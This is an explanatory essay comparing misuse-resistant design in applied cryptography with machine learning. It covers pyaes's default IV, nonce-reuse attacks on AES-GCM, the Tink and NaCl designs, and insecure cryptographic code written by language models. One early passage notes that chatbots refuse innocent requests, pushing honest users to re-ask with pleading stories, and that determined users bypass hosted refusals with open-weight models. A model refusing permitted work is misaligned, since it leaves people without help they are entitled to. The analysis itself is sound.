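# Can machine learning systems be made hard to misuse? A comparison with applied cryptography

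## What does "hard to misuse" mean, and what is in dispute?

A tool is misuse-resistant, or hard to misuse, when its design makes some specified wrong use impossible, unlikely or less damaging. Applied cryptographers, who turn the mathematics of encryption into working software, hold their libraries and ciphers to this standard because even a strong cipher can fail to protect data if a programmer uses it wrongly. Some people think that researchers in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, should design to the same standard. Others reply that researchers are not to blame for what users later do with a method or a model, even if the researchers could have foreseen it.

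The word "misuse" covers two different things. The first is misuse by mistake, in which a well-meaning user employs a tool in a way that defeats its purpose or harms someone. A programmer misuses encryption by mistake when they write a secret key into the code of a phone app, where anyone who takes the app apart can read it. Science Borealis' *A machine learning safety net* describes a similar mistake in machine learning, in which an analyst forgets to scale data before using a model to make a prediction. Because the model was trained on measurements converted to a common range, it returns an answer for the raw data that looks normal but is meaningless.

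In misuse by intent, a user employs a tool, often competently, to do harm. An extortionist who encrypts a hospital's files and sells back the key makes no cryptographic error. For machine learning, *AI safety is not a model property* gives the example of a persuasive email, which a language model can write for a marketing campaign or for phishing, a type of fraud that tricks the reader into handing over passwords or money.

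A programmer will be grateful when a library prevents a mistake, but an extortionist who meets the same obstacle will look for a way around it. Rescorla (2026) points out in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that this distinction is not always clear. Chatbots sometimes refuse innocent requests, so honest users learn to ask again with a pleading story, as attackers do.

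### Ciphers, models and the people around them

A cryptographic library is a collection of routines that programmers call from their own programs. To encrypt a message, the programmer supplies the message and a secret key, and a cipher (a fixed procedure) turns the two into text that nobody can read without the key. Many ciphers also need a nonce, a value that must not repeat under the same key. The nonce, called an initialization vector (IV) in some ciphers, makes two encryptions of the same message look different. If it repeats, the encryption can fail to protect the messages, but the program still runs and its output still looks scrambled, so the programmer gets no warning.

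A trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what it does. Training starts with more or less arbitrary weights and adjusts them until the model's outputs fit the training data. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers and customers reach it over a network, so the provider can filter inputs and outputs. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Rescorla puts the cost of initial training in the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars and describes fine-tuning as relatively inexpensive, so people who could never afford to train such a model can still alter one.

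Cryptographic and machine learning tools both involve a toolmaker, who creates the method, library or model; a deployer, who builds it into a product or service; and an end user, who uses the result. *Introducing the Tink cryptographic software library* (Duong, 2018) presents a library made by security engineers at Google. Those engineers are the toolmakers, the team behind Google Pay is a deployer, and a shopper who pays with Google Pay is an end user who has probably never heard of Tink. In machine learning, the toolmaker might be a laboratory that trains a language model, and the deployer a bank that uses the model to run a help desk. One company can be both toolmaker and deployer, as when a laboratory runs its own chatbot.

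With encryption, the deployer typically makes the mistake and end users are harmed. The deployer may not have written the faulty code. *Python Crypto Misuses in the Wild* (2021) found that only 14.81% of the projects it examined contained a misuse in their own code, and that the other misuses came from third-party code. When misuse is intentional, the wrongdoer is a deployer or an end user, and the victim often had no part in developing, deploying or using the system, like someone who receives a phishing email written with a language model.

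### Russell's scale

In a short series of blog posts, Rusty Russell (2008), a programmer who worked on the core of the Linux operating system, proposed a scale for how hard an API is to misuse. An API is the set of functions through which other programmers use a piece of code. In the opening post, *APIs* (2008), Russell distinguished "hard to misuse" from "easy to use" and argued that the two can conflict. A safety catch makes a gun slightly harder to use and much harder to fire by accident. Similarly, a Linux memory function requires the programmer to state whether the program may wait when memory runs short, although the function could nearly always work that out for itself. Russell defended this requirement because requests that cannot wait draw on a limited pool, and an explicit label makes them easy to spot.

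The scale runs from 10 down to 1, and a sequel, *What If I Don't Actually Like My Users?* (2008), extends it to −10. The table shows all the positive scores and a few of the negative ones.

| Score | What happens to the programmer | Russell's example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cannot get it wrong | An imaginary function called "do what I mean" |
| 9 | The compiler, which translates code into a runnable program, refuses wrong code | A check that halts translation if a file permission makes no sense |
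| 8 | The compiler warns about wrong code | A "smaller of two numbers" function that objects to numbers of different types |
| 7 | The obvious use is probably right | The risky way to end a program is harder to find than the usual way |
| 6 | The name tells how to use it | A function whose name starts with "try", because it can fail |
| 5 | Wrong use always breaks when the program runs | A built-in check that stops the program |
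| 4 | Common convention leads to the right use | Inputs in their customary order |
| 3 | The documentation leads to the right use | None: such an interface is "in trouble" |
| 2 | The source code leads to the right use | Looking up which unit an input is in |
| 1 | The right mailing-list thread leads to the right use | A quirk that survives for historical reasons |
| −3 | The documentation leads to the wrong use | A manual page that opened with outdated behaviour |
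| −7 | The obvious use is wrong | A text comparison that yields "false" when the texts match |
| −10 | Nobody can get it right | A function that can fail without reporting an error |

An interface that removes the option to make a mistake scores 10, the top of Russell's scale, but only for that mistake. For example, Tink gives the programmer no way to supply a nonce where repeating one would make encryption insecure, so only a bug in Tink itself could cause the repetition. Russell conceded that the top score is attainable only under a very restricted definition of misuse, and that a programmer can defeat even a perfect function by not calling it. *Python Crypto Misuses in the Wild* reports that the design of PyNaCl, a Python library for encryption, completely prevents three of the five misuses studied, but it also reports two cases in which programmers had given PyNaCl a constant key.

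A warning from the compiler scores 8, but a warning in the manual scores at best 3, because people open manuals after they are already in trouble and then skim them. A safe default, the value a tool uses when its user chooses nothing, scores 7. An unsafe default scores −7, because the obvious way to use the tool is then wrong. The encryption libraries aes-js and pyaes belong at −7, since they have default initialization vectors that the security firm Trail of Bits describes as dangerous.

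Machine learning tools are at a disadvantage on this scale. Programmers write much of their machine learning code in Python, which checks little before a program runs, so the tools can rarely score an 8 or 9. Even a 5 is hard to get, because a model given unscaled data returns a number instead of crashing.

The scale also assumes that the user wants to get things right. A safety catch prevents accidental shots but not deliberate ones, and a fraudster who gets a convincing phishing email from a model has used its interface correctly. Measuring resistance to intentional misuse would require a different scale, perhaps one based on how much effort or skill a determined person needs to get past an obstacle.

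### The argument and the objection

The case for misuse-resistant machine learning seems to have no founding text. Its parts lie scattered through writing on cryptographic libraries, on security and on data science. Put together, they make an argument like this:

1. Competent people make the same mistakes with a tool again and again, so its makers can foresee them.
2. One toolmaker can prevent a mistake that thousands of deployers would otherwise each have to avoid.
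3. A tool that invites a foreseeable and preventable mistake is therefore badly designed, whatever its manual says.
4. Machine learning methods, libraries and models are also tools that people other than their makers use, and many wrong uses of them are just as foreseeable.
5. Machine learning researchers should therefore design them to be hard to misuse.

For cryptography, there is good evidence that the mistakes recur. *Beyond Static Tools* (2024) cites a study of 269 cryptography-related vulnerabilities, of which 17% came from flawed implementations of the algorithms and 83% from application developers misusing the libraries. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) cites a survey by Egele and colleagues that found at least one misuse in 10,327 of 11,748 Android apps, or 88%. Carelessness is a poor explanation for a rate that high. According to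 the same paper, code written by language models reproduces these errors.

Green and Smith proposed in *Developers Are Users Too* that the makers of cryptographic libraries treat ordinary programmers as their main users and those programmers' failures as critical failures. According to the summary of their later recommendations in H-BRS's *Usable Crypto APIs*, they were opposing the attitude that programmers are experts and "should know better".

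We know less about how well good design prevents mistakes than the confident advice suggests. Shostack + Friends, a security blog, quotes an experiment in which 256 Python developers attempted encryption tasks with one of five libraries, and the simpler libraries prevented insecure choices of parameters. But *Don't forget your classics* (Patnaik, Dwyer and colleagues, 2021) collected 883 recommendations on interface design and related practice from 65 papers and found that researchers had tested fewer than a quarter of them empirically. Only three of the 13 papers specifically about security interfaces were in the tested group. Much of the standard is craft knowledge, which may well be sound.

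Some people argue that machine learning should be made hard to misuse too. Agile Scientific's post *Machine learning safety measures* proposes shrinking the set of models that will run until almost all of them are safe. It partly blames bad models on libraries that are free and very easy to use. This is Russell's conflict again, because ease of use attracts people who can then build something that runs but is wrong.

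All of this evidence concerns mistakes. The conclusion extends to fraud or bomb-making only if design can also hinder people who are trying to do harm. Rescorla doubts that it can hinder sophisticated users, who can turn to open-weight models if a hosted one refuses them.

The objection about blame runs as follows:

1. People answer for what they do and for what they control.
2. Between a published method and a harm, other people make decisions of their own: a deployer chooses the data and the product, and an end user chooses what to do with it.
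3. A general method has more uses than its author could ever examine, while the deployer knows the particular use.
4. Blame for a misuse therefore falls on the deployer or the end user, even when the researcher could have foreseen it.

In 2020 the Facebook researcher Yann LeCun expressed a similar view in a dispute over the image model PULSE, saying that care about bias was more a matter for engineers than for researchers. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, has chronicled the dispute. Volunteer programmers make a similar argument. In *No one owes you supply chain security*, purplesyringa points out that the licence for much free software offers it "as is" and without warranty.

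The argument and the objection are compatible. The argument is about how to design tools, while the objection is about whom to blame, and a researcher who is not to blame may still have good reason to fix a confusing library. The two conflict only if toolmakers are responsible for the results when their designs fall below a reasonable standard. The blogger Soatok takes that position on encryption in *Cryptography Engineering Has An Intrinsic Duty of Care*, asserting that developers unwilling to accept the responsibility should not publish cryptographic code in a form that encourages others to use it, whether or not it is open source.

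The appeal to other people's decisions is also much stronger for deliberate misuse than for mistakes. A phisher has decided to defraud someone, but a programmer who leaves a bad default in place has not made a decision about nonces and may not know there was one to make.

### Principles from 1975

*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018), the write-up of a keynote talk, is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two fields. It takes ten principles for secure computer systems that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975 and applies each to machine learning. The choice of list matters because advice on cryptographic interfaces also descends from it. Patnaik and colleagues trace that advice from Saltzer and Schroeder through Peter Gutmann, who adapted their principles to cryptographic interfaces, to Green and Smith.

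One of the ten is fail-safe defaults, the rule that a system should refuse access unless something explicitly permits it. Ordinary classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, instead give an answer for every input. Papernot imagines an insurer's model with the categories "high risk of cancer", "high risk of diabetes" and "low risk". Given the records of a patient who is merely nearsighted, the model must still pick one. A fail-safe version would withhold any prediction whose confidence fell below a threshold. For a model that keeps learning in use, Papernot suggests training a candidate on each new batch of data, comparing it with the current model on data kept aside, and discarding both candidate and batch if performance shifts too much. Papernot acknowledges that an attacker can adapt to the threshold or introduce changes gradually, so these measures only make attacks harder.

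Papernot is mainly concerned with attackers who manipulate models, not with the analyst's mistake or the fraudster's email. Accidental misuse comes up under economy of mechanism, the principle of keeping designs small and simple. While designing CleverHans, a library for testing models against attacks, its developers found a problem familiar to cryptographers. Users often produced incorrect implementations when they had no clear and simple representation of a model's predictions.

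Papernot then asks what cryptography has that machine learning lacks, and answers: formal definitions. Cryptographers made rapid progress once they could state exactly what an adversary can do and what counts as a win. Machine learning has one comparable definition, differential privacy, which limits what a trained model can reveal about any single record in its training data. A training procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *d* and *d′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible outcomes,

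Pr[*M*(*d*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*d′*) ∈ *S*].

In differential privacy, a smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 1.105, whatever the adversary knows. Papernot found no equivalent for the requirement that a model do its intended task and nothing else. People can state this requirement informally, but nobody knew how to specify it precisely. Proofs are harder still because the theory of how models behave on new data is weak.

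Formal definitions have limits in cryptography as well. Schneier (2023), in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, observes that in practice attackers mostly bypass encryption, because everything around it is much less secure. Some security principles also apply less well to machine learning than others. Papernot endorses open design, the rule that security should not depend on secrecy, arguing that attackers can often reconstruct a hidden model by querying it. But *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), a paper on whether publishing AI research helps people who mean harm, concludes that the security benefits of openness are probably weaker in AI than in computer security.

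## How do cryptographic libraries keep programmers from choosing badly?

The encryption libraries aes-js and pyaes rank near the bottom of Russell's scale because of a single default. They implement AES, the most widely used cipher, for JavaScript and Python respectively. Trail of Bits' *Carelessness versus craftsmanship in cryptography* (February 2026) reports that neither library requires the programmer to supply an initialization vector (IV) in counter mode, a common way to run AES. If the programmer leaves it out, the library silently uses the number 1 every time.

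The example in pyaes's README, the page that introduces the project, creates a cipher from a key alone, so anyone who copies it gets the fixed IV. JavaScript's main package registry lists 850 packages that depend on aes-js. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, estimates that more than 700,000 projects include aes-js, directly or through another package, and that nearly 23,000 include pyaes. Nobody knows how many of these projects are insecure. A program that makes a new key for every message can safely reuse an IV. Many of the affected programs that Trail of Bits found were abandoned or had worse problems, such as a key derived from a four-digit PIN.

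A user reported the default in 2022. The maintainer replied that programmers must understand AES and use it properly, adding "with great power, yadda, yadda, yadda". Trail of Bits wrote to the maintainer in November 2025 and got no answer. Changing such a default is difficult because programs that rely on it would need editing before they could read data they had already encrypted, but the maintainer could have corrected the README without breaking any programs.

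### Why a repeated nonce is dangerous

Counter mode uses AES to encrypt a counter instead of the message itself. The counter starts at the IV and goes up by one for every 16 bytes of message. Encrypting it produces a string of random-looking bytes called the keystream. Counter mode combines the keystream with the message using XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Applying XOR with the same keystream again restores the message. The same key and IV always produce the same keystream.

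Suppose a broker sends the orders "SELL" and "HOLD" under the same key and IV. The table shows the bytes in hexadecimal, with an invented keystream.

| | Byte 1 | Byte 2 | Byte 3 | Byte 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystream | 9A | 3F | C1 | 07 |
| "SELL" | 53 | 45 | 4C | 4C |
| "SELL" encrypted | C9 | 7A | 8D | 4B |
| "HOLD" | 48 | 4F | 4C | 44 |
| "HOLD" encrypted | D2 | 70 | 8D | 43 |
| XOR of the encrypted messages | 1B | 0A | 00 | 08 |
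| XOR of the original messages | 1B | 0A | 00 | 08 |

The last two rows agree because the keystream *S* cancels out:

(*P*₁ ⊕ *S*) ⊕ (*P*₂ ⊕ *S*) = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂.

An eavesdropper who captures both encrypted messages can therefore compute the last row without the key. The 00 shows that the two orders have the same third letter. If the eavesdropper guesses that one order was "SELL", XORing that guess with the last row gives 48 4F 4C 44, which spells "HOLD". A correct guess about any one message also reveals the keystream for those four bytes, and with it the first four bytes of every other message encrypted under that key and IV.

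Trail of Bits found this flaw in strongMan, a web tool for managing virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry encrypted traffic between computers. strongMan used pyaes with the default IV to encrypt its users' private keys in a database. It encrypted their certificates with the same key and IV. Much of a certificate's content is predictable, so it could serve the same purpose as "SELL". Anyone who obtained the database file could work out the keystream from a certificate, decrypt the private keys and impersonate their owners.

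Tobias Brunner, who maintains strongMan, began fixing it as soon as Trail of Bits reported the problem. Soatok Dreamseeker (2026) reproduced and praised the patch on a security mailing list, in *Default IV & other issues in aes-js & pyaes modules*. The patch switches to AES-GCM-SIV, which detects tampering and limits the damage if a nonce repeats. It also gives every stored value a random nonce and its own key. strongMan still contains pyaes, but only to read entries from before the patch. The patch also corrects a comment that said the old code used Fernet, a ready-made encryption recipe that picks its own IV. Someone had apparently adapted Fernet's safe design to use pyaes.

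### One call in place of many choices

The smallest fix for pyaes would have been to make the IV compulsory, so that leaving it out raised an error instead of going unnoticed. But a programmer could still satisfy the requirement with sixteen zeros. *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (Egele, Brumley and colleagues, 2013) found that 1,932 of 11,748 apps supplied a constant IV for CBC, another mode of AES, even though Android's standard library picks a random one if the programmer doesn't specify any. Good defaults don't protect programmers who override them, which is an argument for removing the choice altogether.

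NaCl (pronounced "salt"), a library by the cryptographers Daniel J. Bernstein, Tanja Lange and Peter Schwabe, comes with most of the choices already made. With an older library, the programmer has to pick a cipher, a mode and a key length, and remember to add a separate check for tampering. With NaCl, the programmer passes a message, a nonce and a key to one function that handles all of this. The programmer still has to supply the nonce in NaCl's basic function, but at 24 bytes it is so long that a random one will practically never repeat. libsodium is a more portable version of NaCl, and PyNaCl makes libsodium available in Python.

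This simplicity limits compatibility. NaCl cannot decrypt a file from a business partner whose system uses AES, and its cipher is not on the list that US federal agencies must choose from for sensitive data. Simplicity also limits flexibility. Kane, Lin and colleagues (2018) complain in *High-Level Cryptographic Abstractions* that libsodium, Tink and similar libraries drive experts back to the complicated libraries by stopping them from combining algorithms as they see fit.

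Kane and colleagues propose a compromise, SecAlgo. It has five basic functions (generate a key, encrypt, decrypt, sign and verify) with safe defaults, and experts can change the settings in a separate configuration. SecAlgo checks key settings against an approved list and generates nonces itself. When Kane and colleagues rewrote security protocols using SecAlgo, the programs were about a third shorter and ran only slightly slower. These results don't measure how often programmers make mistakes. The approved list also has to be long to satisfy experts, and it includes 3DES, an old cipher that the US government has since retired.

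Programmers who leave all these choices to a library also depend on its developers to keep making them well. In 2014, *Why does cryptographic software fail?*, by Lazar, Chen and colleagues, cited the Keyczar library as an example of good design because it had just two methods for encryption and decryption and kept keys out of the program's code. In 2021, *Python Crypto Misuses in the Wild* excluded Keyczar from its study because the library was deprecated, meaning that programmers should no longer use it.

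### Templates and warning labels

Google's Tink library has programmers choose from key templates, which are named combinations of settings that Tink's engineers have vetted. A key created from the template AES128_GCM, for example, carries its cipher, key length and nonce length with it. Programmers don't have to repeat those settings at each call, so they can't get them wrong there or accidentally use the key with a different cipher.

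Templates also make it easier to replace an ageing cipher. A team can add a key from a newer template to its set of keys, and old messages remain readable because Tink labels each encrypted message to show which key produced it. The label adds five bytes that other libraries do not expect, which slightly reduces compatibility. Tink offers templates that omit the label, but then the program cannot use it to find the right key.

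Python's cryptography library (cryptography.io) keeps the dangerous functions and labels them. Its "recipes" layer, which includes Fernet, requires no cryptographic decisions. Everything else is in a layer called "hazmat" (hazardous materials). A programmer who wants a raw cipher has to type that word into the program, where a reviewer can search for it. Tink similarly separates the functions that load unencrypted keys, so that a company can restrict who calls them.

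A warning label barely restricts experts, since they can still reach every function. But ordinary work may require ignoring the label. The recipes layer does not offer AES-GCM-SIV, so strongMan's repair imports it from hazmat. Brunner used it correctly, including a key-derivation step that, according to Dreamseeker, most people get subtly wrong. A less careful programmer would have had the same need to ignore the warning and quite possibly made that mistake.

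### Deleting the old options

A library's developers can remove a function, but a protocol has to work between two computers that may run software from different decades. TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, lets a browser and a server negotiate which algorithms to use. For years, each new version added better options but kept the old ones for older devices. Attackers learned to interfere with the negotiation so that both sides settled on a weak algorithm.

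TLS 1.3, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2018, removed most of the options in earlier versions. It has five cipher combinations, down from the hundreds that had accumulated, and all five have built-in tamper detection. It also dropped compression, which could leak secrets, and every key exchange that would let someone who steals a server's private key decrypt old recorded traffic. Both sides compute each nonce from a running count of the messages, so programmers never choose one.

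Under TLS 1.3, companies could no longer inspect their own traffic using a stored copy of the server's key, which some wanted to keep doing. Some network equipment also dropped connections with an unfamiliar version number, so TLS 1.3 connections are labelled as TLS 1.2 and carry the real version number in an extra field. Removing the old options also affects only those who upgrade, and a server that still has to support old devices keeps TLS 1.2 and its old options switched on.

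### How common are the mistakes?

The best-known studies of cryptographic misuse count errors in finished software. Egele and colleagues built CryptoLint, a tool that traces where an app's keys, IVs and other settings come from, and ran it on apps they had downloaded from Google's store in 2012. The most common error, found in 7,656 apps, was using ECB. This mode encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks of text become identical blocks of ciphertext. In 5,656 of those apps, the programmer had written only the name of a cipher, such as "AES", and the library had used ECB by default.

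Nearly three-quarters of the apps with this error thus got it from a default. This is better evidence about design than the overall misuse rate of 88%, which might reflect poor training, haste or many other causes. However, nobody observed the same programmers with a safer default for comparison, and another 2,000 apps requested ECB explicitly.

The 83% figure for application developers' share of vulnerabilities comes from Lazar and colleagues, who sorted 269 flaws reported to a public database between January 2011 and May 2014. But in 79 of the 223 application flaws, the application had not encrypted the data at all, for example when it sent a password over an unprotected connection or wrote it to a log. Better libraries might have prevented the other 144 flaws, 54% of all 269. These include 42 failures to check a server's certificate properly, 35 weak ciphers and 25 keys written into the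 code.

Counts from automatic tools need similar care. Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) found insecure uses of cryptography in 88.1% of 936 open-source Java applications, but this does not mean that attackers could break 88.1% of them. The researchers examined a random sample by hand because earlier studies had not checked how valid or serious their own findings were. Help Net Security's *Popular Android apps are rife with cryptographic vulnerabilities* describes a similar manual check of 28 apps that a tool called Crylogger had tested. Researchers found 14 of them vulnerable to attack, and some of the attacks required the attacker to already have extra privileges on the phone.

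The errors persist in new software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for language models to call outside tools, such as a database search, through programs called servers. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the protocol does not keep messages secret or prove where they came from, so developers who need either protection must add it themselves. Yan and colleagues collected 9,403 servers, found cryptographic code in 720 and confirmed misuse in 142 of those (19.7%). The most common fault was encryption without tamper detection, which TLS 1.3 does not permit.

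That rate is far below the 88% for Android, but the two studies applied different rules to different kinds of software, so the gap is weak evidence of progress. Like the other counts, the MCP study shows that developers left to assemble their own cryptography often get it wrong, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the protocol had come with encryption built in. It also missed some errors. A hand check of 100 servers that had passed found misuse in 5.

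### Does better design reduce them?

*Python Crypto Misuses in the Wild* compares misuse in languages whose programmers use different cryptographic libraries. Of 155 Python projects, 52.26% had at least one possible misuse, compared with 87.9% of the Android apps, which are mostly written in Java. The gap was much wider for ECB, which 3.23% of the Python projects used, compared with 65% of the Android apps. In every Python case, the programmer had explicitly requested ECB. The researchers credit the design of the Python libraries, particularly how cryptography.io steers people towards Fernet.

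The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is loose. The Android apps dated from 2012, and the Python projects were popular open-source software from about nine years later. The Python researchers also used a different tool, and when comparing individual errors they counted only the 85 of its 1,501 findings that it could settle for certain, so the true rate of ECB in Python may well be higher than 3.23%. The MCP study also gives a reason not to credit Python itself. In the largest MCP registry, Yan and colleagues found misuse in 30 of 89 Python servers with cryptographic code, but in only 17 of 112 JavaScript servers.

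Researchers have to assign libraries at random to separate the effect of a library from the effect of who chooses it. *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) reports the first such experiment, the one with 256 Python developers that Shostack + Friends quotes. The developers worked in a web browser, some on symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts, and others on asymmetric encryption, in which a public key encrypts and a private key decrypts. Two reviewers judged whether each solution worked and, if it did, whether it was secure.

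The table shows the results for the symmetric tasks. Each number is the odds of success relative to those for PyCrypto, then the most popular library. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Library | Makers claim ease of use | Odds that the code worked | Odds that working code was secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | No | 1 | 1 |
| M2Crypto | No | 0.26 | 2.2* |
| cryptography.io | Yes | 1.7* | 19 |
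| Keyczar | Yes | 0.10 | 25 |
| PyNaCl | Yes | 1.6* | 11 |

All three libraries designed for ease of use led to far more secure code than PyCrypto. The errors show why. PyCrypto lets users choose a cipher, and eleven chose the obsolete DES, while PyNaCl users had no cipher to choose. This difference is the strongest evidence that removing choices prevents mistakes.

Keyczar shows why a simple interface is not enough. It had the best security score but the worst documentation, and participants completed only 23 of 91 tasks with it, 18 of them securely. A library this hard to use will not protect much data, because most people will switch to another one. Across the five libraries, good documentation and working examples were better predictors than simplicity of whether people could finish a task. They also affected security. Nine of the eleven people who chose DES named blog posts or forum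 answers that turned out to contain insecure code.

Missing features also led to insecure code. PyNaCl had no function for protecting a stored key with a password, so its users wrote their own, often badly. cryptography.io lost nearly all of its security advantage on the asymmetric tasks, most of which required the hazmat layer. No participant using any of the libraries wrote a secure check of a server's certificate. In about 20% of the working solutions, the programmer believed that insecure code was secure, so many programmers would not have known they needed help.

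Uneven dropout may have biased the experiment's results. Of 1,571 people who agreed to take part, most gave up, and those assigned Keyczar or M2Crypto had roughly half the odds of finishing that PyCrypto's users had. The people who persevered with a difficult library may have been better programmers to begin with, which would make Keyczar in particular look better than it is. cryptography.io is a safer example because its users dropped out no more often than PyCrypto's.

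Experts can also misjudge which interface is easier to use. Mindermann, Keck and Wagner (2018) gave each of 28 students one of two libraries for the programming language Rust, and the students did better with the one the researchers had considered less usable. The group was small, but the result is a reason to test a library with users before calling it misuse-resistant.

### When a language model writes the code

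Programmers now leave much of this work to language models, which learned from the same flawed code and forum answers. In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) had two models write 23,760 Java programs for 12 security tasks. Given only a description of the task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 misused a security function in 36.6% of its programs that compiled and used the required functions, and Meta's older Llama 3.3 did so in 58.5%. The researchers found no mistakes in either model's use of digital signatures. The models made most of their mistakes where the code had to handle secrets, set parameters or carry out several checks, which is also where people struggle.

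Telling GPT-5.5 to write secure, modern code cut its misuse rate by 18.9 percentage points, but the same instruction cut Llama's by only 5.2. Relevant reference material helped both models more reliably. Like the people in Acar and colleagues' experiment, the models seemed to do better with examples than with descriptions. GPT-5.5's misuse rate was 23.1% when it received only the official documentation and 10.5% when it received only sample programs. When given a list of known mistakes, GPT-5.5 made none in 1,016 valid programs, although the researchers had drawn up the list from the same categories they tested for.

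These rates are for first drafts, because Lu and colleagues did not let either model test or revise its work, which coding agents now routinely do. They also ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off. The study used only Java's standard libraries, so it cannot show whether a model would make fewer mistakes with a library like NaCl.

A stricter programming language solves only part of the problem. Rust's compiler rejects a nonce of the wrong length, which would rate a 9 on Russell's scale, but it cannot check whether the program has used that nonce before. In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, three older models wrote 240 programs with two standard ciphers. Only 23.3% of the programs compiled, and 57% of those contained a vulnerability. When asked, some models correctly explained how to generate nonces securely, but then failed to produce secure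 code that compiled.

The makers of a coding model can also try to correct its insecure habits by adjusting its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) used 48,000 pairs of programs that differed only in one cryptographic decision, which was secure in one version and insecure in the other. It compared a model's activations for the two versions and extracted a common direction that pointed towards the secure choice. Adding that direction to the activations while a model was writing code raised the share of secure results by 5 to 15 percentage points across five models. The programmer who asks for the code does not need to know about nonces, but whoever runs the model has to build in the correction.

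## How can encryption stay safe when a programmer uses it wrongly?

A library can choose nonces for the programmer, but a bug in the library or a faulty random number generator can still make a nonce repeat. Cryptographers have therefore designed ciphers that lose very little security when this happens. They call these ciphers misuse-resistant, a term they define mathematically, and they prove that the ciphers meet the definition.

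The main worry is AES-GCM, which Preuß Mattsson's *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)* calls the most widely used algorithm of its kind. AES-GCM encrypts the message in counter mode and adds a tag, a 16-byte value that lets the recipient check that nobody has altered it.

### What AES-GCM loses when a nonce repeats

AES-GCM uses counter mode, so messages that share a key and nonce lose their secrecy, as the broker's orders "SELL" and "HOLD" did. Messages encrypted with other nonces stay secret.

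The damage to the tag spreads further. For a message that fits in one 16-byte block, with no other data attached, AES-GCM computes the tag *T* from the encrypted block *C* as

*T* = *C*·*H*² ⊕ *L*·*H* ⊕ *M*.

The multiplication is a special one for 128-bit blocks. *H* is the authentication key, which stays the same for every message under one encryption key. *L* encodes the message's length, and *M* is a mask that depends only on the key and the nonce. If two messages of equal length share a nonce, *L* and *M* are the same for both and cancel out:

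*T*₁ ⊕ *T*₂ = (*C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂)·*H*².

An eavesdropper has seen both tags and both encrypted blocks, so they can divide and take the square root to find *H*. Longer messages give an equation with several possible solutions, and further repetitions narrow these down. With *H*, the attacker can alter any message they intercept under that key, including messages with unique nonces, and compute a tag that the recipient will accept. Antoine Joux, who described this attack while AES-GCM was becoming a standard, called it the "forbidden attack" because cryptanalysts normally assume that nonces do not repeat.

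In January 2016, Böck, Zauner and colleagues (*Nonce-Disrespecting Adversaries*, 2016) tested the 48.4 million public internet addresses that offered encrypted web connections and found 184 servers that repeated nonces. That is only about one in 263,000, but some of these servers hosted pages belonging to Visa and the German stock exchange. Twenty-three used zero as the nonce every time, and another 84 started with a random value and then switched to zero. The researchers also built a working attack that inserts false content into a victim's connection to such a server.

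Errors like these also occur in professional network equipment, not just in beginners' phone apps. Some of the servers were behind Radware load balancers, which distribute web traffic, and Radware fixed the fault when Böck and colleagues reported it. The researchers suspected that a random number generator had failed and that the software had ignored the error and used whatever was in memory as the nonce. They could not confirm this, and most of the server owners they contacted never replied.

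### The odds that a random nonce repeats

The survey also found about 70,000 servers that seemed to choose their nonces at random. This is safe for a while. An AES-GCM nonce normally has 96 bits, so two random nonces match with probability 1/2⁹⁶. Among *q* messages there are about *q*²/2 pairs, which makes the chance of at least one repetition roughly

*q*²/2 × 1/2⁹⁶ = *q*²/2⁹⁷.

For 2³² messages, or about 4.3 billion, this comes to 2⁶⁴/2⁹⁷ = 1/2³³, or one in 8.6 billion. The risk was higher for the servers in the survey, because TLS 1.2 fixes 32 of the 96 bits for the whole connection, so only 64 can vary. The table compares the two cases. For the larger probabilities, it uses the more accurate formula 1 − e^(−*x*), where *x* is the rough estimate.

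| Messages under one key | Chance of a repeat, 64 random bits | Chance of a repeat, 96 random bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2²⁸ (268 million) | 0.2% | 1 in 2.2 trillion |
| 2³² (4.3 billion) | 39% | 1 in 8.6 billion |
| 2⁴⁰ (1.1 trillion) | Practically 100% | 1 in 131,000 |
| 2⁴⁸ (281 trillion) | Practically 100% | 39% |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which standardised AES-GCM, allows at most 2³² messages to be encrypted with one key if the nonces are random. A service that encrypts a million messages a second reaches that limit in 72 minutes and then needs a new key. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reports that participants at two workshops called the limit a significant problem.

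Longer nonces, like the 24-byte ones in NaCl, make accidental repetition far less likely, but only if the random number generator works. A server that always uses zero as its nonce repeats it on the second message, however long the nonce is.

### Misuse resistance as a game

*Deterministic Authenticated-Encryption* (Rogaway and Shrimpton, 2007, the full version of a 2006 paper) defines misuse resistance as a game. An attacker can use two boxes, one that encrypts and one that decrypts, and has to work out whether they are real or fake.

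| | Real boxes | Fake boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker submits a header, a nonce and a message for encryption | The box encrypts the message under a secret random key | The box returns random bits of the right length |
| The attacker submits a header, a nonce and a ciphertext for decryption | The box returns the message, or "invalid" if the ciphertext is not genuine | The box always returns "invalid" |

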